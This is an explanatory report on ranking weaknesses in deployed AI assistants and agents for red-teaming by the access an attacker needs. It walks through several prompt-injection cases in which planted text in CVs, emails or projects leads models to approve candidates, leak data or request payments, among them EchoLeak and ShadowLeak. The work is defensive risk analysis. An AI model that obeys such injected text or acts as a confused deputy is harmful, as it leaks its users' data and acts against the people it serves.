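# How attacker access affects the likelihood that weaknesses in deployed AI systems are exploited, and what to red-team first

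## AI systems, their attackers and the meaning of likelihood

Companies and public bodies offer AI systems as shop assistants, search tools, coding helpers and agents that act on a user's behalf, and some people attack those systems. Anyone on the internet can reach some of the weaknesses attackers look for, anyone who signs up for an account can reach others, and a few are open only to staff. An organisation that wants to find its weaknesses before attackers do must decide where to look first, and one obvious way is to sort them by the access an attacker needs. How good a guide access is depends on what the weaknesses are, who the attackers are and what "likely" means.

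### What a deployed AI system consists of

Most such systems are built around a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to reply to the text it receives. Organisations seldom give the public access to a model on its own. In a hypothetical online shop with an AI assistant, a customer types into a chat window, and a server passes the message to the model together with the shop's standing instructions, known as the system prompt. The server may add documents, such as product pages, reviews or emails, and the model may call tools, which are functions in other software that do things like look up an order or start a refund. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) counts all of this as the system, along with stored memories, monitoring and the human operators. This wide definition matters for security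 because text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can do considerable harm in an agent with permission to change a database.

Both the model and the software around it have weaknesses. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, traces many of the model's weaknesses to a design in which instructions and data arrive through the same channel. The model receives the shop's rules, the customer's message and the text of a product review as one run of words, and nothing reliably marks which of them it should obey. The surrounding software has the faults that any website may have, such as a forgotten login check or a leaked password. Weaknesses in the two can also combine. If the server runs the model's output as a command without anyone reviewing it first, an attacker who can steer the model can also run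 commands on the server.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary software flaws

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce something its developer trained or configured it to refuse. For example, a developer might train a model not to insult people, and a customer might still get it to do so by asking it to play a bad-tempered pirate.

In a direct prompt injection, the user types instructions that override those of the application's operator, here the shop. For example, the shop has told its assistant to discuss only the shop's products, and a customer persuades it to do French homework. This breaks only the shop's rule, because the developer doesn't object to French homework. A single message can also break both the developer's and the operator's rules. Researchers distinguish jailbreaks from direct injections in slightly different ways. Vassilev and colleagues class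 them as overlapping kinds of "direct prompting attack", while Hashemi Natanzi and Tang allow that a jailbreak can be a type of prompt injection or the goal of one.

In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user writes instructions into content that the AI system reads. David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the system to approve it for interview, and the model acts on it. The candidate never needed to log in to the recruiter's software. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish "query access", the ability to send the model messages, from "resource control", the ability to change something it will read. They point out that the victim of an indirect injection is often the system's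 own user.

David C's title compares prompt injection with SQL injection, and the difference between them explains why testers keep finding these weaknesses. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and advises designers to limit what a model can do after a successful injection.

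Exploiting an ordinary software flaw involves no persuasion. MITRE's *CWE-306*, an entry in a public catalogue of weakness types, describes the missing login, where software doesn't check who users are before running a function that needs a proven identity. The entry's example is a banking program that creates an account for anyone who asks. In 2021, a researcher found 86 online storage folders of US municipal records, including tax documents and pictures of driving licences, that opened without a login. According to the security firm Rapid7, public reports of missing-login flaws rose 247% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, though that figure counts disclosed flaws and is weak evidence of how many were attacked.

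Some systems lack a login by mistake, as the banking program does, but many lack one by choice. The shop leaves its chat window open so that strangers can use it. A jailbreak that works there is an unauthenticated weakness, meaning that an attacker can exploit it without logging in, just like the banking program's flaw. Adding a login would fix the banking program's flaw, but in the chat window the jailbreak would still work and only the group of people able to try it would change.

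### Severity, success rate and likelihood

People who call a weakness "serious" or "high-risk" may have any of three quantities in mind.

Severity is how much harm exploiting a weakness would cause. The usual measure for software flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10, with 9 and above rated critical. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, the scoring page of the US National Vulnerability Database, states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The scores also depend on how easy the attack is, including whether the attacker needs an account, so they don't measure severity alone. When a vendor discloses a flaw but withholds the details, NVD assumes the worst and scores it 10, so some flaws score 10 only because information is missing.

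The success rate per attempt is the share of attempts that achieve their goal. For a missing login it is close to 100%, because the software behaves the same way each time. For attacks on models it varies widely with the setting. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's own test results for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model that has since been replaced. Prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards.

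Likelihood of exploitation is the probability that somebody succeeds within a stated period, such as a month. It depends on the success rate and on how many people try and how often, which laboratory tests cannot show. For software flaws in general, the likelihood is low. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) cites a study that found observed attacks on only about 5% of published flaws. A flaw with evidence of real attacks is called a known exploited vulnerability (KEV), and both the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the security firm VulnCheck keep lists of them. In December 2024, CISA's list held 1,228 entries, compared with some 260,000 published flaws, but it includes only flaws that matter to government or critical infrastructure and have a remedy. VulnCheck's list is broader. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 495 additions to it in six months,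 equal to 1.4% of the number of flaws published in the same period. This ratio does not predict what share of the new flaws attackers will eventually use, because exploitation can begin years after publication.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a published forecast that gives each catalogued flaw a probability for the next 30 days. Its documentation, as quoted by CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, describes this as "the probability of observing any exploitation attempts". An attempt anywhere in the world counts, whether or not it succeeds, as long as someone's sensors detect it. The shop wants to know something narrower, which is whether anyone will succeed in attacking it. EPSS also covers only flaws listed in the public catalogue, and a prompt injection specific to one shop's assistant will usually not be listed, so the shop has to estimate the likelihood of such attacks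 itself.

The three quantities can rank the same weaknesses differently. Suppose visitors can get the shop's assistant to write rude verse about the shop. One try in a thousand works, and visitors make 3,000 tries a month. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the success rate per try and n is the number of tries. Here that is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. Suppose also that the shop's internal refund page fails to check amounts, so any employee who enters an absurd refund will get it. The shop trusts its ten employees and puts the chance that one of them tries this in a given month at 1 in 200.

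| Weakness (invented figures) | Severity | Success rate per attempt | Likelihood within a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude verse from the public assistant | Low | 0.1% | About 95% |
| Unlimited refunds from the staff page | High | 100% | About 0.5% |

A tester who ranks weaknesses by severity or success rate would start with the refund page, while one who ranks them by likelihood would start with the verse. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define risk as a combination of likelihood, exposure and impact. That definition is sensible enough, but it leaves open how to weigh the three factors.

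The formula tends to overestimate the chance that an attack succeeds, because it assumes that tries are independent. At a success rate of 17.8% per try against Claude Opus 4.6, the chance of at least one success would have passed 99% within 25 independent tries. VentureBeat reports 78.6% after 200 tries. Repeated attempts presumably resemble one another, so what stops one stops the next. Likewise, if most of the shop's visitors paste in the same prompt from the same website, their 3,000 tries count as far fewer independent ones.

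### Who the attackers are

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang sort attackers by what they can reach. At one end are people who can only send prompts, and at the other are insiders with access to logs and settings. Estimating likelihood also requires a rough idea of how skilled the attackers are, what they want and how many there are. The estimate of their number is the least reliable, because nobody counts attackers.

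Curious users are probably the largest group. They already have access to the chat window, want to see what happens, and stop when they get bored. Some mean no harm and run into a failure by accident. Low-skill attackers want a particular result, such as a forbidden text or a discount, and reuse public prompts or tools without adapting them to the target. Such material is plentiful. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, an account of Microsoft's testing, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) observe that hand-written jailbreaks circulate on online forums much more widely than the mathematically optimised ones researchers favour.

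Criminals who run automated scans are after money and may not care about the model's output. They search the internet for any server with a known flaw, so a small company is as good a target as a large one. Garrity describes attackers who broke into servers running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. They collected login credentials, probably for paid AI services, installed software that mines cryptocurrency, and tried to break into other machines.

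An adaptive attacker studies the target's defences and changes the attack until it works. These attackers are scarcer, and the work takes time, so they need a reason to pick this system over another. They also leave traces. David C expects that an attacker will usually have to refine an injection, and suggests watching for the failed tool calls this produces. Insiders are the smallest group, but they already have a login, know where the valuable data is and can do things that no outsider can. They may act out of a grudge, for money or under pressure from someone else.

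These groups overlap. An attacker may begin as an ordinary user, plant text on a public web page, wait for the AI system to read it, and use the result to gain further access. Automation is also narrowing the skill gap between attackers. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks in which one model writes the prompts, a second is the target and a third judges the replies, with no human needed to refine the prompts. With such a tool, a low-skill attacker can run an adaptive attack without understanding how it works.

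### Red teaming and the order of testing

Red teaming means attacking one's own system, with permission, to find weaknesses before others do. The testers choose an attacker to imitate, try to cause harm that attacker would want, record the steps that worked and report them to the people who can fix the weaknesses. Much of this work is manual, and even Microsoft found that fully manual testing became impractical as its AI products multiplied.

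More testers would help, but they could not try every attack, because the same injection can be phrased in endless ways. A team that has tried five hundred phrasings has learned more about those than about the rest. Attackers can also keep trying for as long as the assistant stays online, while the shop's testers may have two weeks. Vassilev and colleagues caution that evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck could find, and that each evaluation describes the system at a single moment.

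Testing in a better order would therefore help a lot. Mell and Spring write that companies fix about 16% of their software flaws in a month, which would be more than enough if they knew which 5% attackers were going to use. The shop is in a similar position, except that it doesn't yet know what its flaws are.

How far should attackers' access to a weakness decide the order of testing? Access looks like a promising guide because any attacker can reach a weakness in a public chat window, whereas only staff and people who have stolen a staff login can reach the refund page. But the job candidate with the doctored CV had no access to the recruiter's system, and a login that takes thirty seconds to create may stop hardly anybody. Existing advice does not settle the question. A CISA directive that Garrity summarises lists public exposure as one of four grounds for urgent repair, along with evidence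 of exploitation, ease of automation and high technical impact. Bullwinkel and colleagues start from the harm a system could do and work back to the routes that lead to it, which could easily put the refund page first.

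## Listing who can reach each weakness

Before deciding how much access should count, testers need to list who could exploit each weakness. The list is easier to make if they separate the attack from what the attacker needs before starting it. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, do this for a hospital assistant built on a language model. One of the attacks is prompt injection, and its precondition is a way to get text to the model. Someone can meet that precondition by being an ordinary user, hijacking another user's session or intercepting the traffic between a user and the server. A stronger login affects only the precondition, not the injection itself.

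### The access levels

An access level is what a person must have before attacking: nothing, a free account, a paid or identity-verified account, a staff account, or administrator rights. It helps to know how many people have each level of access, what it costs to get, and whether the organisation can trace and ban them.

An anonymous visitor needs only an internet connection. Billions of people have one, although few of them will ever hear of a particular shop. The operator sees little more than the visitor's network address. It can block that address, but the visitor can get a new one by switching connections, and the block may also shut out a whole office or school that shares the old one.

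Requiring a free account keeps few people out if anyone can register in a minute. Some sites text a code to the user's phone to check that a real person is registering, but vendors with racks of SIM cards will receive the code for a fee. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, passing this check cost an average of $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom in the year to July 2025. It cost $4.93 in Japan, which the researchers attributed to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another. But even if the worse vendor charged $0.26 per attempt, including failures, a working account would cost only about $1.24.

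Many shops require only an email address and a solved CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. *Identity Amortization* (2026), which models the cost of fake accounts, estimates that the two together cost 0.57 cents, though it relies on older prices. One phone number can also serve several accounts, which lowers its cost per account. In the Google data behind the model, 58% of abusive accounts belonged to clusters of five or more accounts sharing a phone number.

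A free account at least gives the operator something to ban. But if a shop bans an account after 20 abusive messages and the attacker buys a new account for $0.26, abuse costs the attacker only 1.3 cents a message. A "login required" entry is therefore of little use unless it also records what people have to do to register.

Even fewer people can reach a weakness that requires a paid account. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom roughly one in twelve pays. A card payment also leaves a trail that the operator can follow, but attackers can avoid this by taking over someone else's account. The Independent's *People’s identities are being sold on the dark web for just £30* gives £15 as the average price of a hacked UK Amazon account. Banning a hacked account punishes the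 customer who lost it. Some sellers specialise in accounts that a platform trusts more than most. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a site offering Google Ads agency accounts for between £5 and €300.

An identity check asks for a document and often a selfie or live video. Biometric Update's *Dark web identity trading in cheap ‘full identity packs’ undermine biometric security* describes a survey of 25 criminal markets by AMLTRIX, an anti-money-laundering firm. A British identity, with an ID scan, a matching selfie and personal data, typically sold for $30 to $35, and an American one for $45 to $100. Cryptocurrency accounts that had already passed the check cost $200 to $400. AMLTRIX takes the mark-up as a sign that many criminals fail live checks themselves, which seems plausible. At those prices, a verified account costs roughly a thousand times as much as a US phone code.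 The name the operator has on file may still be a victim's. Verified accounts don't always rank above paid ones, because a service may require an identity check or a fee without requiring the other.

Staff accounts are far scarcer. A small shop may have ten, and an outsider who wants one must get hired, trick an employee or buy stolen access. ThreatCluster cites a Rapid7 figure of about $2,700 for the average price of access to a company's network in 2024. An employee who attacks from their own login risks a great deal, because the employer knows their name and address and can close the account within minutes, but this doesn't deter someone using a stolen login.

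Administrators are fewer still, perhaps one or two people. They can change the system's settings and standing instructions, and sometimes its logs, which makes them hard to trace. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend dividing duties among several people and requiring approval for changes, so that nobody can both make a change and hide it.

None of these levels applies to an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone can download the model and run it on their own computer without a login. The developer cannot see what they ask, and nobody can ban them. They can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. A shop that builds its assistant on such a model can still require a login, but attackers can practise on their own copy of the model first, and the shop will see only the attempts they make on its site.

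### Who wrote the text

A login checks who the user is, but not who wrote the emails, documents and web pages that the system reads for them. An outsider with no account can therefore email an indirect prompt injection to an employee and get a staff-only assistant to act with that employee's rights.

Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that has more rights than an attacker and uses them on the attacker's behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* traces the name to an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user could not have written to that file directly, but the compiler could,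 and it overwrote the billing records. Hardy argues that this happened because the compiler had authority from both its user and its own permission, and had no way to keep the two apart.

With AI agents, the person who lacks the right to see a resource may be a logged-in user. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee isn't allowed to see them, but the agent is, because it also does administrative work. If the agent answers, it has used its own access rights when it should have used the employee's.

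The person who lacks the right may also be a stranger. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, where one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the payment request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user only asked for a summary. The payment software checks the caller's credential, finds it valid, and pays, because it cannot detect that the request came from an email.

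Testers can search for both kinds of case in the same way. For each assistant, they list everything it can read or do, then cross out whatever the least privileged person who can get text into it could read or do anyway. The remaining items are what that person might gain by using the assistant as a confused deputy. If the assistant reads mail from strangers, almost everything stays on the list, because strangers have little access of their own.

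Common development tools leave this gap open by default. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let the programmer choose which tools the model may call, but none checks by default whether a particular call is allowed. If a shop gives its agent a refund tool and relies on these defaults, the model sets the refund amount. In a related test of 27 models, the injected text presented a forbidden action as part of the user's task. Cheaper models, the kind companies use for high-volume work, attempted the action 60% of the time on average, and flagship models 19%. These were attempts in a closed test environment, but in Mellafe Zuvic's demonstration, LangChain carried out such a call under its default settings.

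A programmer can fix the salary example with ordinary code that checks who is logged in and refuses to fetch anyone else's pay. The inbox is harder to fix because the logged-in user is entitled to do what the stranger wants done. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies for this reason, and recommends a rule from a discussion among practitioners that a model processing text from some party should have no more rights than that party has. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then be unable to search the company's files. The rule is sound, but it would prevent email assistants from using those files to answer strangers, which is largely why people buy them.

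### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their organisation's emails, files and chats. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Only employees could open Copilot. But anyone could attack it by emailing an employee, and no setting available to the organisation's administrators would have prevented this (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*).

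*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack that an outsider could carry out on Copilot without an account, inside help or any way of questioning it directly. The outsider needed only an employee's address and an email worded well enough to get past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions. The attack also depended on the employee later asking Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. Copilot would then include confidential details in its answer in a form that sent them to the attacker's server, without the employee clicking on anything.

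Anything in the model's context at that moment could leak, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched from the employee's mailbox, shared files and Teams conversations. Copilot could read whatever the employee could read, so an email to a finance director would have put more data at risk than one to an intern. A check on tool calls, such as Mellafe Zuvic proposes, might not have helped, because Copilot was searching files the employee was entitled to see and the data leaked through the text of its answer.

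Microsoft gave the Copilot flaw a CVSS score of 9.3, while NVD gave it 7.5. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public record of the flaw, Microsoft judged that the attack crossed from one system's authority into another's and slightly damaged data integrity, while NVD judged that it did neither. Both correctly entered "none" for the privileges an attacker needs, even though Copilot sits behind a company login, because that entry describes the attacker and not the product's users.

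Nobody has reported a real attack. Microsoft said it knew of no exploitation, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and CISA's entry in the public record also lists none. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the details came out, so attackers never had published instructions that worked. The lack of reports is weaker evidence that no attacks happened before the fix, because victims probably would not have noticed them. The EPSS forecast is little help because it estimates the chance of exploitation attempts, and attempts to use the original flaw should now fail. On 16 November 2026 it still gave a 7.2% chance of attempts within 30 days, higher than for 94% of listed flaws.

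Other products have had similar weaknesses. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, in which hidden text in an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send out data from the user's Gmail account. The data left from the agent's servers, so an organisation watching only its own computers could have missed it. OpenAI fixed this in August 2025, and there is no evidence of victims. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) covers a coding assistant that could leak a programmer's files after reading instructions in someone else's project. That attack worked only if the programmer opened the project in a particular way and then sent the assistant a message. The list should include such conditions, because an attack that depends on an unusual action by the user will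 succeed less often than one that needs only an everyday question.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, offers a quick test for weaknesses of this type. They appear when a system combines, as Copilot did, access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted people and a way to send data out.

### The shop's five weaknesses

The invented shop has about 50,000 visitors a month, 8,000 registered customers and ten employees, two of whom are administrators. It has fixed its refund page but suspects it has five other weaknesses, W1 to W5.

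W1 is the public chat window, where visitors can jailbreak the assistant into writing abusive text, including the rude verse about the shop. This assistant can read only product pages.

W2 is a server running a tool for building AI agents. An employee set it up for a trial and left it accessible from the internet without a login. The tool is designed to run code that its users enter, so anyone who finds the server can run code on it.

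W3 is an email assistant that only staff can open. It searches the customer files, sends replies and reads incoming mail, including mail from strangers. It therefore meets all three of Willison's conditions.

W4 is a chat agent that looks up orders for logged-in customers. It may show one customer another customer's order, including the name and address. Anyone with an email address can register in half a minute.

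In W5, an administrator could rewrite the standing instructions of the shop's assistants so that the order agent gives customer records to anyone who asks.

| Weakness | Who can reach it | Route | Whose rights the attack uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1: abusive text from the public chat | Anyone on the internet | Typing into the chat window | The public assistant's, which cover only product pages |
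| W2: agent-building server without a login | Anyone on the internet, including automated scanners | Connecting to the server and running code | The server's, including any keys stored on it |
| W3: staff email assistant | Ten employees, plus anyone who can send the shop an email | Typing a request, or writing an email that the assistant reads | Those of the employee using the assistant, including access to customer files |
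| W4: another customer's order | 8,000 customers, plus anyone willing to register | Logging in and asking about an order | The order agent's, which cover all orders |
| W5: changed instructions | Two administrators | Editing the instructions in the settings | The order agent's, under instructions that the administrator chose |

W3 belongs with W1 and W2 among the weaknesses that need no account, because strangers can email the shop. If the shop had listed only who can log in, W3 would have appeared near the bottom with W5, as a weakness that only ten trusted people can reach. W3 isn't necessarily as easy to exploit as W1 and W2, though. A visitor to the chat window sees at once whether a jailbreak has worked and can try again, whereas someone who emails the shop may have to wait days to find out whether anything happened.

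W4 and W3 are both confused deputies, but the shop can deal with W4 more easily. The order database records which customer placed each order, so a programmer can make the lookup tool return only the current customer's orders, whatever request the model sends. Testers can also check this with little effort by registering two accounts and using one to ask about the other's orders.

The entry for W5 is correct only if the weaknesses are independent, and they may not be. If the employee who set up the trial server saved an administrator's key on it, anyone who breaks in through W2 can use that key to change the instructions, so W5 would require no prior access. Garrity describes attackers collecting login credentials from Langflow servers they had broken into, so the shop should find out what is stored on its trial server before it assumes that only two people can reach W5. Nagaraja and Bahsi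 base their method on tracing such paths from an entry point to the harm, because several paths often run through the same component and a single repair can block them all.

### Common mistakes in access lists

The shop nearly left W2 off its list. People tend to draw up these lists from a diagram of the official system, which doesn't include a server that someone started for a two-week trial. Asking the staff helps a little, but people forget, and some have left. Cloud bills, the register of the company's web addresses and a scan of its network from outside are more reliable because they don't depend on memory. The scan matters most because attackers will find the server the same way.

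Shared passwords and keys make the list's counts of who has access wrong. If ten employees use one password for the email assistant, nobody knows how many people have it, and former employees probably still do. The logs show a single user, so the shop cannot tell who did what or remove one person's access without locking everyone out. A similar mistake is to put a key in the code of a public web page so that the page can send requests to the model. Every visitor's browser downloads that code, so any visitor can find the key and use it.

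Another error is to test the login on a chat page but not on the server behind it. The page may require a password while the server accepts messages from any program that knows its address. The list should show what happens when someone sends messages directly to the server.

Lists of people also tend to omit programs. An assistant usually has its own credentials for mail, customer records and other services. Van Tuyl (2026), in *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths*, advises testers to list these non-human identities and find out what each can reach. In Van Tuyl's experience, most teams underestimate how much access these identities accumulate. The shop's order agent, for example, needs to see only one customer's orders at a time but can see every customer's, probably because that was quicker to set up.

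The people who write what the system reads are even easier to miss, because they aren't in any user database. To find them, the shop can list every source of text each assistant uses and who can add to it. For instance, the public assistant reads product pages, so if those pages include customer reviews, every reviewer can put text in front of it. Anyone who writes an attachment, delivery note or support ticket that an assistant reads can do the same.

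A correct list may be out of date within a month. If an employee connects the email assistant to the shop's accounting software, invoices and bank details come within reach of anyone who can email the shop. Someone who reviews only the logins will not notice, because no login has changed.

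## Estimating how much a login lowers the likelihood

Attackers presumably exploit a weakness less often if they have to log in first. To account for this in a ranking, testers need to estimate how much less often. Good figures for AI assistants are hard to find, but testers can make a rough estimate from the records that security firms and researchers have long kept of attacks on ordinary software flaws.

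### How a login puts attackers off

A login lowers the likelihood of exploitation mainly by reducing the number of attempts. The shop has about 50,000 visitors a month but only 8,000 registered customers, and many people who would type something rude into an open chat window won't fill in a form to do it. Customers who register give an email address and often a delivery address, which discourages attacks by anyone using their real details.

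Requiring an account also makes repeated attempts more expensive. Suppose a jailbreak works once in a thousand tries and the shop allows each account 20 messages a day. An attacker who wants to make 1,000 tries in a day needs 50 accounts, which cost $13 at the US price of $0.26 for a phone check. Someone who can sell the result might pay that, but few people would pay it just to get a rude poem. If the shop bans the accounts, the attacker has to buy more.

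A login is most effective against automated scanning. A scanner can send the same request to every address on the internet and record which servers appear to have the flaw. If the flaw is behind a login, the attacker first needs an account on each site, and every site has its own registration form. This helps a small shop a great deal, because most criminals who might attack it have never heard of it and would find it only by scanning.

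None of this makes a single attempt less likely to work, so the benefit depends on how reliable the attack is. The rude verse attack works once in a thousand tries, and visitors make 3,000 tries a month. If a login cut that to 300, the chance of at least one success in a month would fall from 95% to 26%, assuming independent tries as before. A login lowers the likelihood much less for the order agent (W4). Suppose the agent reveals another customer's order half the time someone asks, and that 25 people a month would ask without a login but only four with one. The chance of at least one leak in a month then falls only from nearly 100% to 94%. The login still helps, because it cuts the expected number of leaked orders from about twelve a month to two.

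### Stolen logins

A login requirement does little to stop an attacker who has stolen valid credentials. In 43.9% of the break-ins that Rapid7 investigated in 2025, the attacker got in through a valid account with missing or weak multi-factor authentication (a second check, such as a code from the user's phone), according to its *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026). Software flaws accounted for 24.6% and exposed services for 7.0%.

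The share of cases attributed to valid accounts varies widely. It fell from 56% to 43% between the first and second quarters of 2025 (Rapid7, 2025). For the first quarter of 2026, Rapid7 (2026) attributed only 14% of cases to compromised accounts, compared with 38% to software flaws and 24% to social engineering (tricking people). Some of that drop may come from classifying cases differently, since the firm described social engineering as the previous leader, although it made up no more than about 5% of the 2025 cases.

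These percentages show that counting legitimate account holders is a poor way to estimate who can reach a staff-only weakness. They don't give the chance that a thief will use any particular account, because they cover only successful break-ins that somebody noticed.

Stolen logins are also cheap. Infostealers are malware that copies data saved in a victim's browser, including passwords and session cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in. Rapid7 puts the average price of one victim's data at $10. A criminal who loads a stolen cookie into their own browser is logged in without entering a password or code. Access to large companies costs far more. The average asking price on five criminal forums was $113,275, for organisations with an average claimed revenue of $3.2 billion.

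The shop should therefore include stolen logins in its estimates for staff. Before it fixed its refund page, it put the chance that any of its ten employees would abuse the page in a given month at 0.5%. If each employee also has a 1 in 200 chance of losing a login to a thief that month, the chance that the shop loses at least one is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5%. The thief would still have to find the refund page and want to use it, but if one in five did, stolen logins would add about 1 percentage point, twice the risk from dishonest staff.

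Attackers can also exploit a flaw in the login itself. Rapid7's *Quarterly Threat Landscape Report* (2026) counts 191 serious flaws in the third quarter of 2026 that let attackers bypass authentication. Attackers exploited three of them. This rate, 1.57%, was the highest among the four types of flaw Rapid7 compared, but three cases are too few to prove much.

### The login in CVSS scores

Testers who want a number for the effect of a login may turn to CVSS, because its formula includes one. FIRST, the non-profit organisation that manages CVSS, has since issued version 4, but version 3 is still the most widely used. Version 3.1 calculates how easy a flaw is to exploit as follows:

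Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

AV (attack vector) is 0.85 if attackers can reach the flaw over the internet. AC (attack complexity) is 0.77 if the attack is easy. UI (user interaction) is 0.85 if no victim has to do anything. PR (privileges required) represents the login. It is 0.85 if the attacker needs no account, 0.62 if they need an ordinary account, and 0.27 if they need administrator rights.

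A separate formula gives the impact. If the attacker can read everything, change everything and shut the system down, the impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or 5.87. The final score is the sum of exploitability and impact, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. For a flaw that is remote, easy to exploit and needs no action by a victim, the results are:

| Access the attacker needs | PR | Exploitability | Impact | Score |
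|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 3.89 | 5.87 | 9.8 |
| Ordinary account | 0.62 | 2.84 | 5.87 | 8.8 |
| Administrator rights | 0.27 | 1.23 | 5.87 | 7.2 |

Requiring an ordinary account lowers the score from 9.8 to 8.8, but that doesn't mean attackers exploit such a flaw 10% less often, or 27% less often if one compares 2.84 with 3.89. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) points out that the designers of CVSS chose its weights by expert judgement. Attackers might use the flaw that scores 8.8 just as often as the one that scores 9.8, or a thousand times less often, and the scores would be the same. The weight for an ordinary account would also usually cover both a customer account that takes half a minute to create and a staff account that only ten people have.

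A login lowers the score even less if the flaw lets an attacker harm systems beyond the one that contains it. CVSS then uses higher weights for accounts, 0.68 and 0.50, and a different formula for the total, which *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) sets out. The three scores become 10.0, 9.9 and 9.1, so requiring an ordinary login lowers the score by a tenth of a point. Such flaws are likely to be common in AI agents, which act on other systems using their own rights. Microsoft scored EchoLeak as a flaw of this kind.

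### Comparing exploited flaws with all flaws

Records of real attacks are a better guide than expert weights. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) counts 215 flaws that attackers exploited in the first half of 2026. Attackers needed no prior authentication for 146 of them (68%), and they could reach 142 of those 146 over a network.

It is tempting to conclude that attackers strongly prefer flaws without a login. But if 68% of all published flaws need no login, attackers who picked flaws at random would produce the same figure. The 68% has to be compared with the share among all published flaws, and the natural way to do this is with an odds ratio:

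Ratio = [e ÷ (1 − e)] ÷ [a ÷ (1 − a)]

Here e is the share of exploited flaws that need no login, and a is the share of all published flaws that need no login. Because a includes the exploited flaws too, the ratio is exactly how many times as likely attackers are to exploit a flaw that needs no login as one that does. With e at 68%, the ratio is about 2.1 if a is 50%, about 1.4 if a is 60%, and 1 if a is 68%.

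Jacobs and colleagues found that 70% of the roughly 192,000 flaws published by the end of 2022 needed no privileges. Older flaws lacked version 3 scores, so they estimated whether those flaws needed privileges, using a method that was right 93% of the time when they tested it. With 70% as the value of a, the ratio for Recorded Future's flaws is 0.9, which is no evidence that a login deters attackers.

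However, the same researchers' attack data give a very different result. Of the flaws that their sensors detected under attack in December 2022, 88.1% needed no login. Attackers targeted 5.1% of the flaws that needed no login that month and about 1.6% of the others, a ratio of 3.2.

The two results differ partly because Recorded Future includes flaws that attackers use after breaking in, to gain more rights on a machine they already control. Of its 69 flaws that required authentication, 35 were not reachable over a network. The shop is more interested in the 176 flaws that were reachable, and 81% of those needed no login. Like the 68%, that figure is not useful by itself. It needs to be compared with the share that needs no login among all published flaws that attackers can reach over a network.

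More recent data from Rapid7 cover only flaws that score 7 or above. In the third quarter of 2026, attackers newly exploited 43 of these flaws, and 34 of them (79%) could be exploited remotely without a login or any action by a victim. Among all the flaws Rapid7 tracked, 46% met these conditions, which gives an odds ratio of 4.4. With only 43 exploited flaws, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 9. The ratio also reflects all three conditions together, and the login may not be the one that matters most.

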